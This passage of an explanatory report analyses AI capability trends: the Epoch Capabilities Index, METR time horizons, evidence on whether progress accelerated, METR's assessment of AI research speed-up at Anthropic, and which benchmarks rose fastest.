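| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | Fixed |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | – |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | – |

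GPT-4 still held the record at the end of 2023. The record rose by less than three points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and by 14 points in the next seven months.

One way to interpret a point is to convert it into METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with capability. Their formula implies that the horizon doubles about every four and a half points on the index's scale.

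Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities. When they compared predicted scores with actual ones, Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, and several of them did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than expected on SWE-bench Verified. Two models with the same index score can therefore have quite different strengths.

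The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain. Most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is flat, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the tests look harder than they are.

### Two accounts of the speed-up

Epoch AI has published two descriptions of how the frontier sped up. In the first, it took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and picked out the 17 that had set a record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a single date, trying 5,000 possible dates, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

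Epoch checked whether the second line was worth adding with two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which penalise a model for each additional parameter. The two-line model scored better on both, with 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC (lower is better). When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines beat one in 90% of the samples on AIC and about 80% on BIC. The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence, with an estimate of 1.85-fold and a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

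In the second account, from September 2026, Epoch AI divided the models by type instead of date. The record score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and the record score among reasoning models rose by 14 points a year from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The two periods overlap by five months because developers kept releasing strong non-reasoning models until February 2025. Epoch counts every later model as a reasoning model.

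The first account thus gives a speed-up of slightly less than twofold, and the second slightly more. Their figures for the recent pace are nearly the same, so most of the difference comes from the earlier pace. The first account includes the rise of about seven points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which the second leaves out because it starts with GPT-4.

The two accounts also disagree about when the change came. The first puts the break five months before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In the second, the line for reasoning models starts almost five points above the line for other models. The first account's two lines have to meet, so they can't show such a jump, and the best fit probably starts the steeper line early to make up the difference.

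Simple comparisons between record-holders show how much depends on where one divides the period.

| From | To | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 7 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 17 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 15 |

GPT-4's interval is nine points wide, so the figure of 2 could easily be several points too low or too high. The apparent acceleration between the two middle rows, more than sevenfold, is therefore uncertain.

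Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by about 40% from October 2024, according to Epoch AI. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* likens the index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine its intervals. It also points out that benchmarks and models influence each other's development. Both measures could therefore share the same distortion, so their agreement may be weaker confirmation than it seems.

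Progress may have accelerated again in late 2026. Extending the reasoning-model trend gives a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored right at the upper end of that interval. But GPT-6 Astra was well within its interval in September, and one high score is not enough to establish a new trend. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, though the simulated speed-up had a single, well-defined starting point.

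### The test on unseen data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more strictly in April 2026, by asking which curves could predict later results from earlier ones. It used four measures:

- the index itself, with GPT-3.5 added;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, version 1.1;
- a mathematics index, which Epoch built from individual questions in MATH's hardest level, FrontierMath, a mock AIME and the contests in *MathArena*;
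- a similar index for WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

For each measure, Epoch compared eight curves.

| Curve | How progress behaves |
|---|---|
| Global linear | One constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | A constant rate with at most one change |
| Log-augmented linear | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
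| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | The rate becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch first fitted the curves to the early data, up to June 2024 for the index, and compared their predictions with the later scores. It then added one data point at a time, refitting the curves and repeating the comparison until it had used all the data. Epoch judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months following each fit.

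The choice of models could also affect the result, so Epoch repeated the analysis with four versions of the data. One used only record-setting models, another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two used daily values of the record so that periods with many releases would not count more than periods with few. Epoch also checked whether removing one observation, or a tenth of the daily data, changed which curve came first. The broad conclusions stayed the same across these checks.

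Progress had accelerated on the index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across those three, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models brought a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several curves with continuing acceleration also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. The results are strong evidence that progress became faster after 2023, but they do not show whether it moved to a new constant rate or was still accelerating in April 2026.

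The three measures are not fully independent either. FrontierMath results go into both the Epoch Capabilities Index and the mathematics index, and many of the same models appear in all three measures.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code for each WeirdML problem, with no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at working under these limits. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis might have missed a real acceleration.

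The three measures that accelerated consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch therefore cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much. The analysis also cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of other changes, because developers were increasing inference compute and using more reinforcement learning in the same months.

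### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company's own models may improve at a different pace from the frontier, and it may not have released its best ones. In August 2026 METR sent a small team into Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

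The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, which includes scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded overall that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

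The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks and so gets higher scores than Epoch AI would give it.

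Epoch's public scores provide a rough check independent of Anthropic's internal tests. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year. From then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. But the result depends heavily on the last model. If the second period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, the score rose by 16 points a year, 1.3 times as fast as in the first period.

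The public scores are therefore consistent with either a lasting acceleration or one large step that came with the class of models that includes Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single step was a valid reading of the public models but argues that the internal models rule it out. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

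Outsiders cannot check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the question.

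### Did AI cause the speed-up?

The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is less certain than its size. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. The frontier's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, since Anthropic's models did not start improving faster that year. Anthropic had a break of about the same size in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused the first break, it may also have caused the second. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to AI assistance, because agents were not good enough then.

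This fits METR's view of how the acceleration began, but not its guess about what sustains it now. Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so on nostalgebraist's account the later speed-up must have come from expanding reasoning training rather than introducing it. We cannot tell from the public scores which explanation is right, because both imply a steeper line from late 2025.

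If METR is right, AI must be speeding up researchers' work by far more than a factor of two. A model's capability depends on both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the pace of progress doubles while growth in compute stays the same, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast.

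Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Without extra computing power, tripling the pace would then take nine times the labour, and doubling it would take four times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of around 12.

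The agreement between those last two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because staff may misjudge their own productivity and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. The estimate also starts from a doubling, and replacing that with METR's figure of 1.4 in the same first steps gives roughly a threefold increase in labour.

### Training loss, algorithms and compute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different record of progress, the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from large amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts that text. He proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

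Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis on its own for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
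| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four, yet it scored 12 points below o3. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, so nearly all of o1's 15-point gain over GPT-4o must have come after pretraining. This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning, and the longer reasoning it made possible, caused the 2024 jump. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140.

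The table also helps in judging METR's assessment. All seven AECI scores in it are within two points of Epoch AI's, so Anthropic's internal index gives much the same results as the public one for models up to April 2025. The two indexes could still differ for the 2026 models, on which the estimated speed-up depends.

Kaplan also objects that a company could change its measured loss by rearranging its training or reformatting the test, and that a limit on loss might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan would therefore track several things together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

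The public record can lag behind the models that laboratories have built. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2.

Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in 2025. Grok 4 scores 147 on the index, and every 2026 Claude model in Epoch's September data scores at least 152. Most of those Claude models therefore scored higher than Grok 4 with less than a fifth of its estimated training compute.

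Ho and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by combining the index's capability scores with estimates of training compute. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a score that took 10^26 training operations to reach would take fewer than 3 × 10^24 two years later.

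## Which benchmarks rose fastest

Which benchmarks rose fastest depends on which of the four measures of speed in use is chosen. The simplest is percentage points gained per year. The second is log-odds gained per year, which gives more weight to gains near 0% and 100%. The third is the number of months from a test's launch until the best score passes 90%, or the human score. The fourth is the doubling time of the time horizon. FrontierMath's Tier 4 ranks in the top three on each of the three measures that cover it, but many other tests rank differently from one measure to another.

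### Points and log-odds

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* reports that the best SWE-bench score rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, a gain of 67 percentage points. The log-odds of that score, ln(score/(1 − score)), rose from −3.1 to 0.9, a gain of 4.0. The best OSWorld score rose from 12.2% to 66.3%, a gain of 54 points, and its log-odds rose from −2.0 to 0.7, a gain of 2.7.

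A rise from 90% to 99% is only 9 points, but it increases the number of successes per failure 11-fold, from 9 to 99. This adds 2.4 to the log-odds, almost as much as OSWorld's 54-point rise, which increased successes per failure 14-fold. On SWE-bench, the ratio grew 55-fold.

SWE-bench scores rose at a rate of 58 points a year over 14 months, and OSWorld scores rose at 34 points a year over 19 months. In log-odds units, the annual gains were 3.4 for SWE-bench and 1.7 for OSWorld.

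### The comparison

Each rise in the table runs from an early score to a later one above 90%, or to the latest dated score if none is that high. The score above 90% is not always the first, so the months to 90% are upper limits. The last column comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which covers only some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Rise | Points a year | Log-odds a year | Months from launch to 90%, at most | Months for horizon to double |
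|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 12% (May 2024) to 96.7% (December 2024) | 145 | 9.2 | – | About 3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6% (July 2025) to 98% (September 2026) | 78 | 5.5 | 14 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months | 86 | 3.9 | Not reached | – |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 2% at most (November 2024) to 38% (November 2025) | 36 | 3.4 | Not reached | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20% (February 2025) to 77.3% (February 2026) | 57 | 2.6 | Not reached | – |
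| SWE-bench Verified | 4.4% (October 2023) to 93.9% (by June 2026) | 34 | 2.2 | 32 | – |
| OSWorld | 12.2% (April 2024) to 90.2% (August 2026) | 33 | 1.8 | 28 | Roughly 2–6 |
| GSM8K | 55% (October 2021) to 92.0% (March 2023) | 26 | 1.6 | 17 | – |
| GAIA | 15% (November 2023) to 74.5% (September 2025) | 32 | 1.5 | Not reached | – |
| MATH | 6.9% (March 2021) to 94.8% (December 2024) | 23 | 1.5 | 45 | 2–6 |
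| LiveCodeBench | 50.3% (December 2024) to 90.5% (September 2026) | 23 | 1.3 | 30 | 2–6 |
| HumanEval | 28.8% (July 2021) to 92.0% (June 2024) | 22 | 1.1 | 35 | – |
| WebArena | 14.4% (July 2023) to 74.3% (early 2026) | 23 | 1.1 | Not reached | Roughly 2–6 |

AIME rose fastest in both points and log-odds. SWE-bench Pro came second in points, but FrontierMath Tier 4 came second in log-odds because its score ended close to 100%. Both benchmarks' gains are somewhat inflated, Tier 4's by repairs to faulty problems and SWE-bench Pro's by copied solutions. FrontierMath's easier tiers gained about as many points a year as OSWorld, but almost twice as many log-odds units, because they started so close to zero.

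GSM8K ranks in the middle of the table by points and log-odds, but it was the second-fastest to reach 90% because it began at 55%. MATH's log-odds rose at almost the same rate, but MATH took up to 45 months to reach 90% because it had about two and a half times as far to go.

OpenAI announced o3's 96.7% on AIME before releasing the model. The full o1, which did come out that December, scored 74%. That still beat GPT-4o by 3.0 units in seven months, or 5.2 a year, nearly as fast as the rise on Tier 4. The table leaves out GPT-5.2's later score of 100% because the log-odds of a perfect score are infinite.

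Codeforces is not in the table because a contest rating has no maximum. By the Elo formula, the rise from GPT-3.5's 260 to o3's 2,727 corresponds to an increase of 14 log-odds units in about two years. But these are the odds of beating a human contestant, not of solving a problem, so the figure is not comparable with those in the table.

Benchmarks can also be compared by how long AI took to match human scores. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviewed cases in which AI overtook experts and found that it repeatedly took one to two years to go from well below their level to matching or exceeding it. OSWorld fits this pattern, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the students' score 22 months after the test's launch. WebArena is an exception, with its best agent still four points below the human score after about 31 months. Margondai and colleagues count only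 tests on which AI overtook people, so they understate the typical wait. They also give less weight to results that may reflect contamination or that come from a laboratory's own testing.

### Time horizons on nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR published a study of whether other kinds of task showed the same exponential growth as its software tasks. For each of nine benchmarks with public scores, it estimated how long a person would need to complete the tasks.

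METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people came from very different sources. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, METR used times noted by experts, and for OSWorld it used the lengths of recorded demonstrations. Thomas Kwa timed himself on MATH problems and got 24 of 28 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used his experience practising for job interviews to estimate about 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. For a mock AIME, METR divided the contest's 180 minutes among its 15 questions, assuming the longest takes five times as long as the shortest.

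METR lengthened some of these times to allow for human failures. For example, the students completed 72.36% of the OSWorld tasks, so METR divided the OSWorld times by 0.7236. A two-minute task then counts as 2.8 minutes, the expected total time if people try the task one after another until someone succeeds.

METR then fitted the same kind of logistic curve as in its main study, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. Where only overall scores were published, METR could not tell how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, so it assumed the average slope from its own tasks, about 0.6 log-odds units for each doubling in length. It then looked for the horizon that would produce the observed score.

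As a simplified example, suppose every OSWorld task takes a person two minutes. A score of 12.2% has log-odds of −2.0, which puts the horizon 3.3 doublings below two minutes, at about 12 seconds. A score of 66.3% puts it 1.1 doublings above two minutes, at 4.4 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled 4.4 times in 19 months, or once every 4.3 months.

With the slope fixed in this way, the time horizon is essentially log-odds in different units. The two measures diverge when slopes differ between benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, success falls much more steeply with task length than on METR's own tasks, so each doubling of the horizon requires a larger gain in log-odds. METR found that assuming a slope of 0.6 for LiveCodeBench made the horizon appear to grow too fast.

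METR's announcement, quoted by David Orban (2025), gives a median doubling time for horizons of about four months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months. The extremes in the full text are slightly different: about 3 months for the mock AIME and about 20 for Tesla's driver-assistance software. Horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming were all 50 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. No domain showed growth clearly slower than exponential.

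Time horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming but grew at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. By this measure, computer use improved about as fast as programming, whereas WebArena is near the bottom of the table by points and log-odds.

METR used a different method for the Tesla figure. It took the average distance between points where a driver had to take over, converted it to time at assumed speeds, and multiplied by ln 2, or 0.69. If failures occur at a constant rate and average an hour apart, a car has an even chance of lasting 42 minutes without one. METR thinks that Waymo, which does not publish comparable data, is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the slow growth may be specific to Tesla rather than general to self-driving.

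A time horizon is not meaningful for tests where task length has little effect on a model's success rate. METR left video tests out of its main analysis for this reason. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

The individual doubling times are rough because the growth rate depends heavily on the estimated task lengths, and several of those estimates are based on one person's experience. The agreement among many tests is better evidence than any single figure, but all the tests except driving are benchmarks. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning.

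### Gains outside mathematics, coding and agents

The AI Index allows a comparison with other subjects. In 2024, the best score on GPQA rose by 48.9 points, and the best score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images such as diagrams, rose by 18.8. In 2025, scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,700 expert-level questions on dozens of academic subjects, rose by 30 points. The table includes several other tests that Stanford HAI covers.

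| Test | Period | Rise | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract grid puzzles | 2025 launch to February 2026 | Under 5% to 84.6% | Over 79 | Over 4.6 |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 2024 to early 2026 | 15% to 93% | 78 | 4.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 2024 | 38.8% to 87.7% | 49 | 2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2025 | 87.7% to 93% | 5 | 0.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 8.8% to 38.3% | 30 | 1.9 |
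| Humanity's Last Exam | To November 2026 | 38.3% to 74.2% | 36 | 1.5 |
| RLBench, simulated robot arms | 2022 to 2025 | 48% to 89.4% | 41 | 2.2 |
| TaxEval v2, tax questions | November 2024 to early 2026 | 74% or more to 77.1% | 3 at most | 0.2 at most |

GPQA rose by 2.4 units in 2024, comparable to the faster-rising software tests, so rapid progress was not confined to mathematics and code. On the Diamond set, the hardest part of GPQA, o3 was the first model to beat the experts' score of 81.2%, about a year after the test appeared.

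The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.8% in early 2025 to 74.2% in November 2026, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced those models. The score rose by more percentage points in 2026 than in 2025 but by fewer log-odds units, so progress sped up by the first measure and slowed down by the second.

Some of the rise came from Fable 5.2's access to tools, which the models of early 2025 lacked. According to R&D World, Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them in June 2026, while GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% without tools and 52.2% with them. Tools may therefore explain 5 to 11 points of the 65-point rise.

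Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly in early 2026. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, which the model has to work out and apply to a new case. The best commercial systems were far behind people at the end of 2025, but Stanford HAI lists a score of 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. People had succeeded in 62% of their recorded attempts. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still counted such novel problems among people's more durable advantages, but they relied on the end-of-2025 results, which were out of date by then.

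On several professional tests, scores have barely risen. The 15 best models on TaxEval v2 scored between 74% and 77.1%, and they included a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. On CaseLaw v2, a test of legal research, GPT-4.1 still ranked second in early 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What the fast and slow risers share

The benchmarks that rose fastest have checkable answers. Most cover mathematics or software, where laboratories concentrate their efforts, and most started with scores below 25%. Those that rose slowly are more varied and include driving, robotics, some professional work with documents, and possibly reading clocks. On ClockBench, the best model read only about half of the analogue clocks in March 2026, compared with 90% for people, though a result from one date can't show how fast scores are rising. Robots completed only about 12% of household tasks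 in a 2025 simulation contest.

The best-supported explanation for why some benchmarks rose fastest is that their answers can be checked, which reinforcement learning depends on. In Epoch AI's tests, progress sped up with reasoning models on the three measures dominated by mathematics and programming, but not on WeirdML, even though a computer can also check its programs. MortgageTax, in which models extract dates, parcel numbers and amounts from tax certificates, is another counterexample. A program can check all of these answers, yet the 15 best models, including GPT-4.1, scored within 3.5 points of one another in early 2026. Checkable answers therefore seem to help but not to guarantee fast progress. A proper test would compare training on checkable and uncheckable tasks in the same subject.

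The role of laboratory attention is harder to establish. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated six AI companies competing over 40 monthly rounds. The companies learned from their scores which abilities the benchmarks rewarded and shifted their research budgets accordingly. The benchmarks gave reasoning and coding more weight than customers did, so companies that followed the scores neglected some of what customers needed. The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but it assumes that companies respond to scores, so it cannot show how strongly real laboratories do. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses.

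One experiment with clocks suggests that attention to a weakness is sometimes not enough to fix it. Stanford HAI reports that Fu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 artificial images of clocks. The models improved on familiar designs but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Models that confused the hour and minute hands also became worse at judging where the hands pointed. A larger or more varied training set might have worked better.

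A low starting score leaves more points to gain, but it does not guarantee a fast rise. MATH began at 6.9% and FrontierMath Tier 4 at 6%, yet Tier 4's log-odds rose almost four times as fast. Much of the difference is probably due to timing, since MATH's rise began in 2021 and ended with the first reasoning models, while Tier 4 appeared when such models were already common.

Timing also affects the comparison between SWE-bench and OSWorld. Over roughly the same period, OSWorld rose faster, although SWE-bench had risen twice as fast in the AI Index's figures. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 80.9% in late 2025, or 1.7 log-odds units a year. OSWorld rose from 14.9% in October 2024 to 66.3% in late 2025, or 2.2 units a year.

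Benchmark makers may also choose subjects in which they expect progress soon. METR considers this plausible and notes that it would bias a comparison like its own towards fast-moving fields, but it did not test this. A test would require a sample of tasks chosen without regard to expected AI progress.

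## Why rates of progress are hard to compare

The measured rate of progress depends partly on the unit. WebArena scores rose slowly in points and log-odds, but time horizons on the same tasks grew about as fast as those in programming. A score can also rise steadily even if the underlying ability improves unevenly. Comparisons over several years include models that were tested with different tools and budgets, and by different testers.

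### Order and distance

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. This would make them ordinal scales, which give only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts, so the step from 1°C to 2°C is as large as the step from 2°C to 3°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so 200 kelvin is twice as hot as 100 kelvin, whereas 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Claiming that AI progress is speeding up requires at least an interval scale, and claiming that a model is ten times better requires a ratio scale.

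The number of benchmark tasks a model solves is a stand-in for its ability, so a model that solves 40 tasks is not necessarily twice as able as one that solves 20. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but few people would say 50% better.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) uses the 300 problems in FrontierMath's three easier tiers as an example. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. The score rises by the same amount whether the model has become much better at mathematics or has picked up one skill that 60 similar problems required. It can even be unclear which of two models is better, such as when one solves 40% of the easier tiers and 20% of Tier 4, and the other solves 60% and 5%.

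Combining many benchmarks does not remove the problem. The index's equation assumes that one S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched, links capability to scores on every benchmark. On any given test, a rise from 12% to 27% then counts as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at the bottom and top, which would make the first rise count about twice as much as the second. Lewis points out that the two versions fitted the data about equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation. The scores therefore can't be used to determine which curve is right, although the choice of curve determines how large a gain in capability each rise represents.

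Lewis thinks this choice matters little overall, because the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. It matters more near the top of the scale. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so it has to be replaced with a slightly lower one. Treating it as 99.9% gives log-odds of 6.9, while 99% gives 4.6. Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the new model as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates. Two weeks later, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reported that the value substituted for a perfect score affects the new version of the index.

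### A straight line on one chart, an exponential on another

The index has risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, while time horizons have grown exponentially. The two trends show much the same progress, because the horizon doubles about every four and a half index points by Ho and colleagues' conversion. If a model with an index score of 130 had a horizon of ten minutes, each nine-point gain would quadruple it, to about 40 minutes at a score of 139 and 160 minutes at 148.

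| Index | Gain | Time horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | – | 10 minutes | – |
| 139 | 9 points | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 148 | 9 points | 2 hours 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| 157 | 9 points | 10 hours 40 minutes | 8 hours |

Progress can look explosive or steady depending on whether it is expressed as a multiple or as a number of doublings. Lee calculates from the time horizons that GPT-5, at three hours, could complete tasks 5,400 times as "hard" as GPT-2 could, at two seconds. The same gap is a little over 12 doublings.

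Lewis shows that reading the minutes as amounts of ability leads to a strange conclusion. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's at 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than 293, so a single update would have brought more progress than the whole history of AI before it. Any exponential has this property, since each doubling adds as much as everything that came earlier. The measurement was also very uncertain. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or fewer might have put Opus 4.6 at 8 or 20 hours, though a more precise figure would not make the conclusion less strange.

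The exponential growth in time horizons may come from how long tasks take people, rather than from exponential growth in AI ability. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task approaches the limit of their ability. An adult recalls the multiplication tables much faster than a child can work them out, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer far sooner. Research on human response times likewise finds that differences in ability multiply the time taken. If Lewis is right, a model whose ability rises by equal steps will have a time horizon that grows exponentially.

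Lizka is more favourable to time horizons and counts them among the few measures with natural units. This is a good reason to prefer them for questions about how long a task a model can do, but it does not make the step from one hour to two equal in difficulty to the step from 11 hours to 12. METR (2026) warns that other reasonable selections of tasks could give quite different trends, and notes that its own tasks are all self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

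### Tests built around the models

The index and the time horizon both began rising faster in 2024, but Lewis argues that they may share a measurement artefact, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation that progress accelerated. Benchmark makers choose tasks that separate existing models, and many tests released from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, at which reasoning models excel. If the newer tests produce larger gaps between models than the older ones did, steady progress will seem to accelerate when the newer tests replace them.

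Lewis found some evidence of such a change by running Epoch's published code. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. The equation allows for this by giving each benchmark its own slope, but the correction relies on the assumption that all the curves have the same basic shape.

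About the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single actions that take a person seconds, and most of the rest require many actions in a row. Suppose a model gets each action right 90% of the time. It will complete 35% of tasks that need ten actions (0.9¹⁰). If its success rate on single actions rises to 95%, it will complete 60% of them. A five-point gain on the short tasks therefore produces a 25-point gain on the longer ones. Lewis finds that progress on METR's tasks sped up at about the point where models could already complete the short tasks and further gains came from the longer ones.

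The seam can also make a model's estimated horizon fall when its results improve. If all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks are changed to successes, its estimated horizon falls by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

WeirdML was the only measure in Epoch's April 2026 analysis that did not accelerate. This result fits this account, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a fairly gentle slope. It also fits Epoch's explanation that developers had not trained their models for WeirdML's unusual conditions.

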